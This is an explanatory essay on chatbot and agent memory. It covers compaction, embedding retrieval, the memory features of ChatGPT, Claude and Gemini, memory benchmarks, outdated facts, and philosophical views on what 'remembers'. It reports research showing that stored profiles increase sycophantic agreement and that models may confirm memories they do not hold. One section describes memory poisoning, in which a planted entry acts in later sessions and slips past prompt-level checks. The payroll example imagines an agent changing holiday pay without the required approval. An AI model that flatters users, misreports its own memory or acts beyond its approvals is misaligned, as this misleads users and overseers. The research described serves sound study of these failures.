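The weights are the same in both conditions. The difference comes from software that shortens long conversations, stores text and finds it again.

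### Compaction

A conversation can outgrow the context window, and the replies often get worse well before that. Compaction deals with both problems by replacing old messages with something shorter. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on the server when a request exceeds a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens by default and can't be set below 50,000. Claude writes a summary, the server puts it in a special block, and the reply continues from there. On later requests, the server drops everything before that block.

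The default instructions are for Claude to write down anything that would help it continue the task, including the next steps and what it has learned. They include a warning that the original history may no longer be accessible. A programmer can replace these instructions, for example with a request to preserve code and variable names.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version in which the application decides when to compact. The application can keep the last few turns word for word, and work can continue while Claude writes the summary. A program that handles customer complaints could compact after every few tickets, so that it never summarises a case halfway through. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compacts much later by default. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, the threshold is 90% of the context window, which would be 900,000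 tokens for a model with a one-million-token window.

Suppose an agent has spent a day repairing a company's payroll program and its history has reached 200,000 tokens. The server replaces the history with a 4,000-token summary. The example is invented, but the losses are typical.

| In the history | In the summary | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 tokens of program files | "The fault is in the overtime function" | Yes, by opening the files again |
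| 50,000 tokens of test results | "Two tests still fail" | Only for the current version of the program, by running the tests again |
| 25,000 tokens of reasoning, including two abandoned repairs | "Rounding earlier did not work" | No, though it could redo the work |
| 5,000 tokens of messages, one of which forbids changes to holiday pay until Priya approves them | "Be careful with holiday pay" | No, unless someone kept the transcript and the agent can search it |

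Losing the requirement for Priya's approval is the most dangerous omission, because the agent cannot tell from the summary that a condition is missing. It might change the holiday pay very carefully but without asking anyone.

Summarizing inevitably loses some information. If the model's vocabulary has V tokens, there are V to the power of 200,000 possible histories of this length, but only V to the power of 4,000 possible summaries. A vast number of histories must therefore produce the same summary, and the model treats them alike from then on. An adding machine can discard separate entries because later totals depend only on the running total, but nobody knows in advance which details later turns of a conversation will need. The University of Virginia module makes this criticism of summaries and adds that names, numbers and quotations tend not to survive several rounds of summarizing. If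 a phone number has an 80% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

### Written summaries and opaque items

Because Claude's summary is ordinary text, a programmer can read it, notice that the condition about Priya is missing and put it back before work continues. OpenAI's version returns an encrypted item, which OpenAI says carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens and is not meant for people to interpret. The application has to send it back without knowing what it contains.

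Other content usually remains alongside the item. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes earlier documentation in which the service kept every user message verbatim and replaced only the model's replies, tool results and reasoning. Under that rule, the instruction about Priya would have been kept in full. OpenAI's current guide says only that the new context can include some items from the old one.

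How compaction starts also affects what is carried over. If an application gives the model a new tool in the middle of a conversation, such as one for looking up tickets, the tool remains available after an automatic compaction. But if the programmer triggers the compaction by hand within an ordinary request, they have to supply the tool again.

OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the encrypted item contains text or internal numbers. Its earlier documentation described the item as preserving the model's "latent understanding", which sounds closer to a key-value cache. The current guide describes the model as producing a "summary", which sounds like encrypted text. If the item is text, it differs from Claude's summary only in who can read it. If it holds internal numbers, the model receives more than notes from its past, and the claim that everything reaches it as text needs an exception.

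### Finding one remark among thousands

Compaction works within a conversation. Before the software can use Alex's March remark in November, it has to find the remark among everything else Alex has written.

The usual method begins by splitting stored text into pieces, often of a few hundred tokens, though short notes can stay whole. A piece covering a whole afternoon's conversation mixes too many subjects, and one as short as "Yes, the second one" means little on its own. Neighbouring pieces often overlap so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context.

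Another network, called an embedding model, converts each piece into a vector. Its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Rijo (2026), in *Agent memory*, gives the example of a search for "budget pacing" that finds a note about "daily spend limits", although the two phrases have no words in common. When a new question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares its vector *q* with the vector *n* of each note:

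cos(q, n) = q · n / (|q| |n|)

The bars stand for a vector's length. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple labels. In this example, each vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text concerns food, places and work. Alex's request for a restaurant near home gets the vector (4, 3, 0), which has length 5.

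| Stored note | Vector | Dot product | Lengths multiplied | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't eat gluten | (5, 0, 0) | 20 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.80 |
| Moved to Chicago for a new job | (1, 8, 4) | 28 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 0.62 |
| Prefers office meetings before noon | (0, 3, 4) | 9 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.36 |

If the software is set to use the two best matches, it copies the text of the notes about gluten and Chicago into the prompt along with Alex's request. It uses the vectors only for the search. The model then processes the notes like any other text and can look for gluten-free restaurants in Chicago, even though Alex's request mentioned neither the diet nor the city.

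The method finds notes on the right subject, whether or not they are still true. If the store also contained an old note, "Lives in Delhi", with the vector (1, 8, 3), that note would score 0.65 and displace the one about Chicago, so Alex would get a list of restaurants in Delhi. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, use a similar example of a user who has moved to explain why memory takes more than retrieval. A good memory system should stop recommending restaurants in Delhi but might still remember that the user once lived there.

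Some systems combine several searches. Cloudflare's Agent Memory, which Rijo describes, runs five at once, including one for exact keys and one that compares vectors, and merges the results with a method called reciprocal rank fusion. A note's score is the sum of 1/(*k* + rank) over every list it appears in, where *k* is a constant, often 60. This favours notes that several searches return. With *k* = 60, a note that comes first in one list and third in another scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, while a note that comes first in only one list scores about 0.016.

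The model can also start a search itself. When a user asks Claude to continue an earlier discussion, it can call a search tool, and the user sees the call in the chat. In September 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to list its tools and found one that searched past conversations by topic and another that fetched recent ones by date.

### Who decides what to write down

In the simplest arrangement, the user decides what the system remembers. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that people can type facts into a settings page or tell Gemini in a chat, "Remember that I don't own a car." ChatGPT's first memory feature, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, also depended mostly on clear cues like this. The facts it saved went out of date, and OpenAI now compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

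Claude makes many of these decisions itself. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves separate topics during a chat. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health or religion, though users can allow this. Alex might have to allow it before Claude would save the remark about gluten, depending on how the system classifies an allergy. Claude won't save some information, such as immigration status and financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

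For memory, ChatGPT now relies mainly on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming. The process goes through many past conversations and updates what ChatGPT has on record, so it can save a fact without anyone asking it to. It also revises entries as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Under the older system, ChatGPT might keep recommending takeaways in Singapore after the user had returned home.

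| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What adds to the memory | A background process, and the user's requests | Claude during a chat, and the user's requests | The user, in settings or in a chat, or by importing |
| Other sources it can use | Past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, on paid plans | Past chats, custom instructions and connected Google apps |
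| When it uses them | When ChatGPT judges that they would improve a reply | When the user refers to an earlier chat, for past-chat searches | When Gemini judges that they could help with an answer |
| What the user can inspect | A summary that may omit some details, and sources for some replies | A list of all saved topics | Saved facts, and a memory summary |

Google only recently began offering the memory summary. In *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, Keverenge (2026) reported in November that the feature was officially for adult subscribers in the United States, though it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

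A list of separate notes is easier to check than a summary that the system keeps rewriting. Users can still switch back to the older ChatGPT list where OpenAI offers the choice. In the newer version, the summary on the settings page doesn't show everything that could affect a reply, so even the user can't see the whole state.

The system may also store the same fact in several places. To remove it completely from ChatGPT, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the original chat, any file that mentions it and the link to an app that contains it. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. In Claude's current system, deleting a conversation does not delete the topics Claude saved from it. The previous version removed deleted conversations from its summary.

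### Moving memories to another assistant

*Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) describes how users can bring memories to Gemini from other assistants, a feature Google introduced on March 26, 2026. The user pastes a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, which summarizes the user's preferences, relationships and background. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini, which saves the details for later chats. Users can also upload a ZIP file of their old conversations, then search and continue them in Gemini. At launch, the feature wasn't available to business accounts, people under 18, or users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

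*A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) examines Google's demonstration of the import. The pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of what the old assistant had stored. Gaertner objects that such a log records a system's interpretation of what a person meant more than what the person said. If the old assistant left something out or misunderstood it, the text pasted into Gemini has the same fault unless the user corrects it first.

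The import supports the functional view in one respect. After a few minutes of copying, a new assistant can give the name of a user's sibling and leave meat out of recipes, so whatever produced that behaviour in the old product has evidently moved to the new one. A key-value cache could not normally be transferred this way, because it works only with the model that computed it. But the import is also consistent with the stateless view, since Gemini can use the log without having taken part in the original conversations.

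Google also renamed its "past chats" feature "memory" at the time. Under either name, Gemini could draw on earlier conversations.

### Agents that keep notes in files

An agent that works on a project for weeks can keep its own notes. Rijo describes a memory tool that Anthropic announced in September 2025, which gives Claude a file directory and commands to view, create, edit, rename and delete files. Claude issues the commands, but the developer's software carries them out and may store the "files" as rows in a database.

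In the payroll example, the agent could create a file with the line "Do not change holiday pay until Priya approves." That line would survive any number of compactions, because the summary doesn't replace the file. If a model has a memory tool, Inspect can warn it before a compaction so that it can save what it needs.

The notes still have to fit in the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads instruction files named CLAUDE.md when it starts. It also keeps a directory of notes for each project, indexed in a file called MEMORY.md. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index. At roughly four characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 6,000 tokens. These tokens take up context even when most of the notes are irrelevant to the task, so Rijo remarks that memory "competes for the same limited context it is meant to relieve."

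### Reorganising notes between sessions

Notes that accumulate for months repeat and contradict one another. A payroll agent's files might contain "Run the tests with make test" from August, "make test fails on the new server" from September and "Use make check instead" from October. Between sessions, a program could send all three to a model with instructions to merge them, then replace them with "Run the tests with make check". The next session would start with one short, current note. But the agent would no longer have the reason for the change, and it could find a mistake in the merge only if the program had kept the old versions.

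OpenAI's dreaming does this kind of work on a user's chat history, and its name suggests a comparison with sleep. Anthropic's earlier memory system, which some Enterprise customers still have, used a simpler schedule. It updated a summary of the user's conversations every 24 hours and added that summary to the context of each new chat outside a project.

A job of this kind can change the state while nobody is using the product. Alex could close the app on Monday and get a different answer to the same question on Wednesday because the job had merged two notes on Tuesday. A key-value cache can expire overnight, but its contents don't otherwise change. Changes made by the job make the system look less like a resent transcript and more like something with its own history. They also make it harder for a user to trace a reply to a particular remark.

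### Two designs from 2023 and what followed

Much of this machinery appeared in research prototypes before companies sold it. *Generative Agents*, published in April 2023 by researchers at Stanford and Google, described a simulation of 25 characters, each with a "memory stream", a growing list of observations in plain English. To decide what a character should recall, the program scored the entries by how recent, important and relevant they were.

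Cosine similarity alone would capture only relevance. If recency, importance and relevance are each scored from 0 to 1 and count equally, yesterday's breakfast might get 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 1.2. A quarrel from last month might get 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, a total of 2.0, so it would rank first when the two people meet again. The program also periodically had a model condense many observations into more general "reflections". ChatGPT's background process similarly turns many separate remarks into a smaller record.

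MemGPT, from a team at Berkeley, followed in October 2023. It borrowed from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer has by moving data between fast memory and a disk. In MemGPT, the context window served as the fast memory. It always held a small block of lasting facts, such as the user's preferences. The full conversation history and a separate archive of documents stayed outside the window, where the model could search them. When the window was nearly full, the program warned the model, which then selected what to save, much as an agent in Inspect can today.

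The University of Virginia module reports that MemGPT did better than cutting off old messages or repeatedly summarising them, on both long documents and chats spanning several sessions. Its advantage over summaries is that it can keep the original text in storage and search for a detail when someone asks about it. The software became an open-source framework called Letta. Commercial versions of the idea soon followed, beginning with OpenAI's first tests of memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. Amazon now sells a service that stores an agent's raw conversations, for 30 days by default, and extracts facts, preferences and summaries from them for longer-term use.

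### The reply that the model is only reading notes

People who call the model stateless can accept everything in this account of the software. They reply that the model is reading notes about a past of which it has no other trace. Loomba and Leong write that what feels like remembering is "the model being handed its notes again and again." They mention that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a person can't form new lasting memories. Someone with this condition could write "no gluten" in a diary and follow the instruction every day, but would have to learn it anew from the diary each morning.

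The model uses stored notes even when they are false. If someone changed "gluten" to "peanuts" in a stored note, the model would recommend restaurants that are safe for people with peanut allergies, just as it accepts earlier replies that a programmer has invented. The system can also save false notes itself. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too much concludes that the user can now eat gluten, and saves that. In later conversations, the model receives this guess in the same form as facts the user stated.

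This is a strong argument against saying that the model remembers, but it doesn't refute the functional claim. Alex's remark in March changes the answer in November, and the product's own software carries it forward. A diary that a friend reads aloud is outside the person with amnesia, whereas the same company supplies the chatbot's model, the notes and the program that chooses which notes to insert, and Alex can't use one without the others.

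The phrase "no other trace" is accurate only for a fixed set of weights. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models. Alex's remark could therefore affect the weights of a later model. But that model would have learned from many people's text at once, and in November it would still need a note identifying the person asking about restaurants as the one who can't eat gluten.

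## How reliable stored memories are, and how they change behaviour

On the functional view, a product remembers Alex's remark about gluten if it still has the remark in November, drops it if Alex's diet changes, and uses it when Alex asks about restaurants. A store that only kept remarks would be closer to an archive than to a memory. Tests from 2026 suggest that the best memory systems keep facts well, but most systems are much worse at revising them.

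### What the standard tests ask

LoCoMo, a 2024 test, uses ten long conversations. According to *Hippocampus* (2026), two language models with invented personalities and life events wrote the conversations, and people then edited them to be more consistent. Some of the test's questions depend on a single remark, while others require combining several remarks or working out when something happened. The conversations average about 16,600 tokens, according to *AMA* (2026), so each fits easily in a current context window.

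LongMemEval, also from 2024, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Its commonly used short version, LongMemEval-S, pairs each question with a chat history of roughly 115,000 tokens. A system has to find facts, combine them across sessions, reason about dates, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and recognise when the history doesn't contain an answer.

In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) report that their own company's system scores 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo, about one point above the best earlier results they found. The system keeps a timeline of events, a network of people and projects, and a set of curated documents. It searches all three and can cite only evidence it has opened.

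Some reported scores are not comparable. *FluctlightDB* (2026) reports 487 correct answers out of 500 on LongMemEval-S, but on the harder question types its software gave the model the sessions that contained the answer. The grading is also lenient. Under the instructions reproduced in *HEAMS* (2026), a reply that repeats an outdated fact counts as correct as long as it also gives the current one.

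*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to LongMemEval that tests memory of work instead of chat. Its 451 questions cover what an agent could have learned from websites it has used before, such as which steps a task requires or which recurring fault to avoid. The histories contain up to 115 million tokens, far more than any context window holds. Without the history, the best model answered 14.1% of the questions correctly. The best system reached 72.5% by storing the records as files and having a coding agent search them with some specialised guidance. An ordinary coding agent scored 69.3% on the same kind of files, so most of the result came from general skill at searching files.

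### Memory systems compared with the plain transcript

Instead of using a memory system, a developer can put the whole history in the context window, or search the original transcript and copy the best matches into the prompt without first extracting facts or writing summaries. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared both methods with six memory systems on LongMemEval-S and on BEAM, a test of longer conversations. The table also includes LoCoMo scores collected in *EnSIMem* (2026) and results from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026).

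| Test | Whole history | Search of the transcript | Mem0 | A stronger memory system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, published scores | 82.5% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 86.3% (Memora) |
| LongMemEval-S, answered by Qwen3-30B | 22.2% | 78.0% | 57.0% | 64.0% (LightMem) |
| BEAM, answered by Qwen3-30B | 24.4% | 56.2% | 42.7% | 53.9% (MemoryBank) |
| LongMemEval, answered by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6% | Not reported | 59.4% | 65.6% (StateMem) |

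Giving the model the whole history works well on LoCoMo, where the history is short. On LongMemEval, the result depends heavily on the model. Qwen3-30B scored only 22.2% with the whole history, perhaps partly because the software cut the oldest text from histories longer than 100,000 tokens. With ten passages from the same transcript, it scored 78.0%, using about 1,800 tokens per question instead of 95,700. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better with the whole history, and no memory system in that comparison beat that result.

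Scores also depend heavily on the quality of the search. With a weaker embedding model, searching the transcript scored 63.2%, about the same as LightMem. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with eight search methods and eight limits on how much text the model received. Searching the transcript still did best overall, although memory systems did better with some small models and very tight limits.

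To find out where information was lost, the researchers gave the model the stored entries from the relevant parts of the BEAM conversations directly, without a search. With four of the six systems, the model still did substantially worse than it did with the original transcript, so those systems had probably lost useful details when writing their entries. MemoryBank and A-Mem had kept nearly everything, but their accuracy was 21 to 22 points lower when they had to find the entries themselves. A-Mem took more than three and a half hours and used 2.7 million tokens to prepare its entries for an average LongMemEval-S history, yet scored only 47.4% on that test.

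These results support the claim that deployed systems can retain and retrieve information from past interactions. They give weaker support to the claim that condensing those interactions into notes improves recall, because a good search of the original text often works at least as well.

### How accuracy changes as the history grows

*MemOps* (2026) compares two versions of a test, one with the relevant remarks next to each other and one with them spread through a long history. Most models were less accurate with the long history, by varying amounts, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did slightly better.

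Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when the answer is in the records it receives. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini only the records that contained the answers, and it scored 65.3%. When they cut those records to the relevant passages and added short notes on procedure, it scored 86.3%. The notes may account for part of the gain.

Memory stores have the same problem. *MoM* (2026) reports tests on streams of artificial facts in which later facts replaced many earlier ones. As the history grew from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens, the MemoryOS system's accuracy on simple questions fell from 41% to 16%. The share of outdated answers from Mem0, another system, rose from 43.8% to 59.2%. Mem0's designers intended it for conversations, so it may do better in ordinary use. Newer models have also overtaken most of those in these studies, so the current size of the effect is uncertain.

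Clearing out old material can therefore help as much as storing it. Rijo cites a 39% improvement from Claude's memory tool, but Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* gives that figure for the memory tool combined with context editing, which removes old tool results from the context window. Context editing alone improved performance by 29%. If the original score had been 50, context editing would have raised it to 64.5 and the combination to 69.5, so the memory tool would have added five points. Anthropic used an internal set of search tasks and did not publish the original score or a result for the memory tool alone.

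### When a stored fact stops being true

A system can retrieve the current fact and still give the outdated answer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements and a question that needed only one of them. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the needed fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The current fact was still in the prompt, so the drop was not caused by a failure to retrieve it.

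An outdated memory can be worse than none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to choose the right tool for each task. Those with memory could store what had worked before. Partway through, the correct choice changed without notice. After that, an agent with append-only memory, which never removes a record, succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. TEPA, a system that withdraws a record after repeated failures, succeeded on 95%.

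Overwriting old records with new ones did not help, and also gave 21%. In this test, the agent stored a new record only after a success, and it rarely succeeded while following an old one, so it seldom replaced old records.

The paper also gives a condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let *p* be the probability that the search returns an outdated record, *f* the probability that the agent follows it, and *b* the gain in success rate from records that are still correct. Append-only memory is worse than no memory if

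p × f > b

If the search returns an outdated record in 80% of tasks and the agent follows it half the time, outdated records cause 40 failures per 100 tasks. Correct records would have to add more than 40 successes to outweigh those failures.

A fixed program, not a language model, made the choices in this experiment, so the result shows what happens when an agent trusts its records but not how often a language model would do so. The researchers also ran a question-answering test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% with either overwriting or TEPA. The model therefore also did worse when its store kept outdated facts, though this test did not include a run without memory.

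Correcting one note may not be enough, because the system may have drawn conclusions from it. Suppose a product infers from Alex's diet that Alex wouldn't enjoy a brewery tour, and saves that too. If Alex later says that the diagnosis was wrong, the note about the tour can remain. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) measures the effect with 462 questions. After the researchers corrected the original fact, accuracy was 90.7% with the outdated conclusion still in the store and 99.6% without it. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length, so the harm came from the conclusion's content.

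When a stored fact changes, it is hard to find every affected note without discarding good ones. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a system that records which notes depend on which. When the system discarded every note that depended on a changed fact, the rate of wrongly discarded notes rose from 5.2% to 25.0%. Many of those notes had other support or were still true.

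### Changes that nobody announces

People often don't say when something they said earlier is no longer true. A user who once mentioned living in Seattle may later talk about setting up utilities at a new apartment in Portland, and a user who cycles to work may break a leg. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 such cases, with three questions about each. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall with the whole history in its context window.

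| Type of question | The same fact has changed, as with the move | A related fact has changed, as with the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still do this? | 92% | 69% |
| A request that assumes the old fact is true | 30% | 14% |
| An ordinary request that depends on the new fact | 71% | 55% |

The model usually recognised that a fact was out of date when someone asked directly. It was much more likely to accept the outdated fact when a request assumed it was still true, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user "rides every day".

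Most memory systems did not help. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% on its own, between 5.1% and 8.3% with four of them, and 17.8% with LightMem. LightMem's search returned the new information for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact, but the model still failed on 99% of those. When new information arrived, LightMem often found the related old entry but marked only 3.3% of such entries for an update. Both versions then stayed in the store, with nothing to show which was current.

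Chao and colleagues also built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides which old entries to retire as soon as new information arrives. With the same GPT-4o-mini, it scored 68.0%. On a different measure, used in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, CUPMem scored 51.7% and that paper's own system scored 52.0%, so the problem is far from solved.

LightMem's failures count against calling the store a memory because, like a passive record, it kept two incompatible facts without reconciling them. CUPMem's result counts in favour, because its store changed in response to new information while the model's weights stayed the same. Mistakes alone do not rule out memory, since people also act on outdated beliefs.

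The failures vary from product to product. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti correctly marks old facts as replaced but does not use the marks when it retrieves facts. LangMem either keeps everything or rewrites the facts as a chronology, depending on the model it uses. Mem0's step for resolving conflicts was lost between two releases, although its documented interface stayed the same. A test score may therefore hold for only one version of a product.

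### False and planted entries

Anyone who can get text into a store may be able to influence later conversations. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an entry planted during one ordinary interaction can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Checking the new prompt for attacks may miss it, because the harmful text comes from the product's own records. The longer a false entry goes unnoticed, the more conclusions the system can build on it. In the study of outdated conclusions, systems that corrected only the original error fell further behind as the delay grew.

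Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They recorded which operations each work dealt with, and works often dealt with more than one.

| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Undoing its effects | 27 | 6% |

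None of the surveyed works reported how often a system recovered after its store had been corrupted, or what resources recovery required. Ding and colleagues do not consider their survey a complete count of the field. But most of their searches looked for work on subjects such as deletion and undoing, so these subjects could be even rarer in the field than in the survey. The share of works that dealt with forgetting, auditing or undoing rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

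### Using a memory without a reminder

Most tests use direct questions about the past, such as "What can't I eat?" Alex asks for a restaurant instead, and the system has to recognise that the diet matters. *MemUse* (2026) compares answers to direct questions with the use of the same information in a natural reply. Varying how much memory the models had changed scores on direct questions by 33 to 34 points. Scores for natural use changed by at most 8 points and did not consistently improve with more memory.

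Adding Mem0 or Letta raised natural use well above its level in those simpler arrangements. Good software can therefore help, but a high score on direct questions is weak evidence that a product will bring up the right fact at the right moment, which is what matters on the functional definition.

### Whether profiles make models more agreeable

A stored profile can also change how a model treats the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 3,298 messages with and without a one-paragraph profile. The messages came from invented users and invited the model to agree with something it should have questioned or corrected. An automated grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, decided whether the model had agreed inappropriately.

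Adding a profile of the user who sent the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different user had little effect. The increase therefore depended on the profile's information about this particular user, not just on having a profile in the prompt.

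*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement with users. But profiles did not have this effect in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because the model wrote them poorly, and information about the user did not make GPT 5.1 more agreeable.

The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a clean version of the test for state, because the weights and the user's message were the same and only the stored information differed. It also shows that stored information can affect more than which facts a model mentions. But the profile reached the model as ordinary text, so the result fits the stateless view equally well. The study also used fictional users and messages that invited agreement, so it can't show how common the problem is in real products, whose stores may contain little relevant information.

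### Whether long conversations change a model's character

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also placed conversations of 32,000 tokens before the message. Conversations that revealed a user's personality and views raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user. Length alone evidently didn't cause the increase, because an equally long conversation about mathematics, science and programming lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points.

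A long conversation also weakened the effect of a profile. When the technical conversation came between the profile and the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with neither the profile nor the conversation. The profile may matter less when it is far from the message.

This is evidence that earlier conversation can shift one trait slightly, but not that a model gradually becomes a different character over weeks of use. The researchers used ready-made conversations and had each model write only the final reply, so the model never responded to its own earlier behaviour. In some hybrid models, the recurrent state carries much of an assigned persona, but someone explicitly requested that persona.

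A model can become more agreeable after reading another user's conversation. This also complicates the comparison with memory, because the model is responding to the kind of text in its context window, not to its history with the person it is talking to.

### Whether models describe their own memory correctly

There is little controlled evidence on whether models describe their own memory correctly. *OP-Bench* (2026) defines one relevant failure, in which a model confirms a memory that is not in its store. For example, a user might say, "As I told you, I'm allergic to peanuts," when the only saved note is about gluten. A model that tends to agree with users may confirm the peanut allergy.

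Questions that the history cannot answer offer a partial measure. LongMemEval-S has 30 of them. In one of the controlled comparisons by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, the best memory system correctly recognised 23 as unanswerable, and the best transcript search method recognised 21. On BEAM, the corresponding scores were 76.2% and 61.2%. Memory systems may therefore be better at recognising unanswerable questions, but even the best one failed on nearly a quarter of those in LongMemEval-S.

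These questions test whether a model can report what its records contain, not whether it can explain how its memory works. If the search missed the note about gluten, a model could also say sincerely that Alex never mentioned it. Within a single call, the model can't distinguish a fact that was never saved from one that the search didn't find. A list of saved notes, where the product provides one, is therefore better evidence of what the system has kept than the chatbot's account.

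## Whether the model, the conversation or the whole system does the remembering

If a chatbot tells Alex, "I remember that you can't eat gluten," it isn't obvious what "I" refers to. The model's weights contain nothing about Alex, and the computer that produced the sentence may never have handled a message from Alex before. The fact is stored in a database, which people don't usually think of as someone who remembers.

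In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) shows that "I" can refer to different things from one sentence to the next. When a chatbot writes "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" can only refer to something that outlasts the conversation, since any improvement would come from later training. When it writes "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively", "I" refers to something within the conversation. If the user then brings up a remark from a chat in another window, the chatbot could reasonably deny having made it.

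### Chalmers's four candidates

The most detailed list of candidates comes from the New York University philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Chalmers does not assume that a chatbot is conscious or has real beliefs. He says a system has quasi-beliefs if one can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs. He admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", because even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has them (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

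One candidate is the model, meaning an architecture and a set of weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting it. The model is a mathematical object that need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, while the thing the user is talking to apparently does. The same weights can also produce such different behaviour in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of it.

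A hardware instance is a particular physical machine running the model, and it doesn't correspond to a single conversation. One user's successive messages may go to machines in New York, Texas and California, in which case no one machine handles the whole conversation. Each chip also processes many people's conversations at once. If the chip that processed Alex's remark remembers it, then by the same reasoning it also remembers the remarks of everyone else in the same batch.

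A virtual instance is the model as it runs on one conversation, whichever machines do the work. This definition avoids both hardware problems. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Such a conversation would involve two virtual instances, even if the user noticed no break.

Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a chain of instances in which each succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversation history, including the latest exchange, as its context. A thread can run through several machines and several models. Chalmers describes succession as roughly a memory relation, because each instance has the history of the one before.

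### The shopping cart

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* retells Chalmers's answer to the worry that something spread over so many machines may not be a single thing. He compares it to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. A shopper who adds a kettle on Monday can find it there on Thursday, although different servers may have produced the page each time. The cart still exists as a virtual object, which lasts because its contents are preserved.

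The comparison shows that something can persist even when it moves between machines. It doesn't show that what persists remembers in any richer sense. A cart is only a record that software reads and updates, so someone who thinks a chatbot merely reads notes could accept the comparison.

Chalmers also draws a comparison with *Severance*, a television series in which a procedure divides employees' memories between work and home. Each employee is one person if identity depends on the body, but two if it depends on memories and desires. Chalmers leans toward the second, psychological view for both people and AI. On that view, two separate chats with the same model would involve two conversation partners, because neither has the other's history.

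Congdon objects that the links in the chain could be much shorter. A program could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token. Congdon hasn't tried this but expects the reply would still be coherent. It would read like the work of one partner, although neither model had written two tokens in a row. Congdon concludes that threads, if they exist, exist token by token. Chalmers could reply that each model still receives all the text so far, which is what succession requires.

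### What a change of model loses

Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers should have stopped at the virtual instance. Their main example comes from research at Anthropic, in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab ..." and wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A pattern for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, and attention carried that plan forward to the later words.

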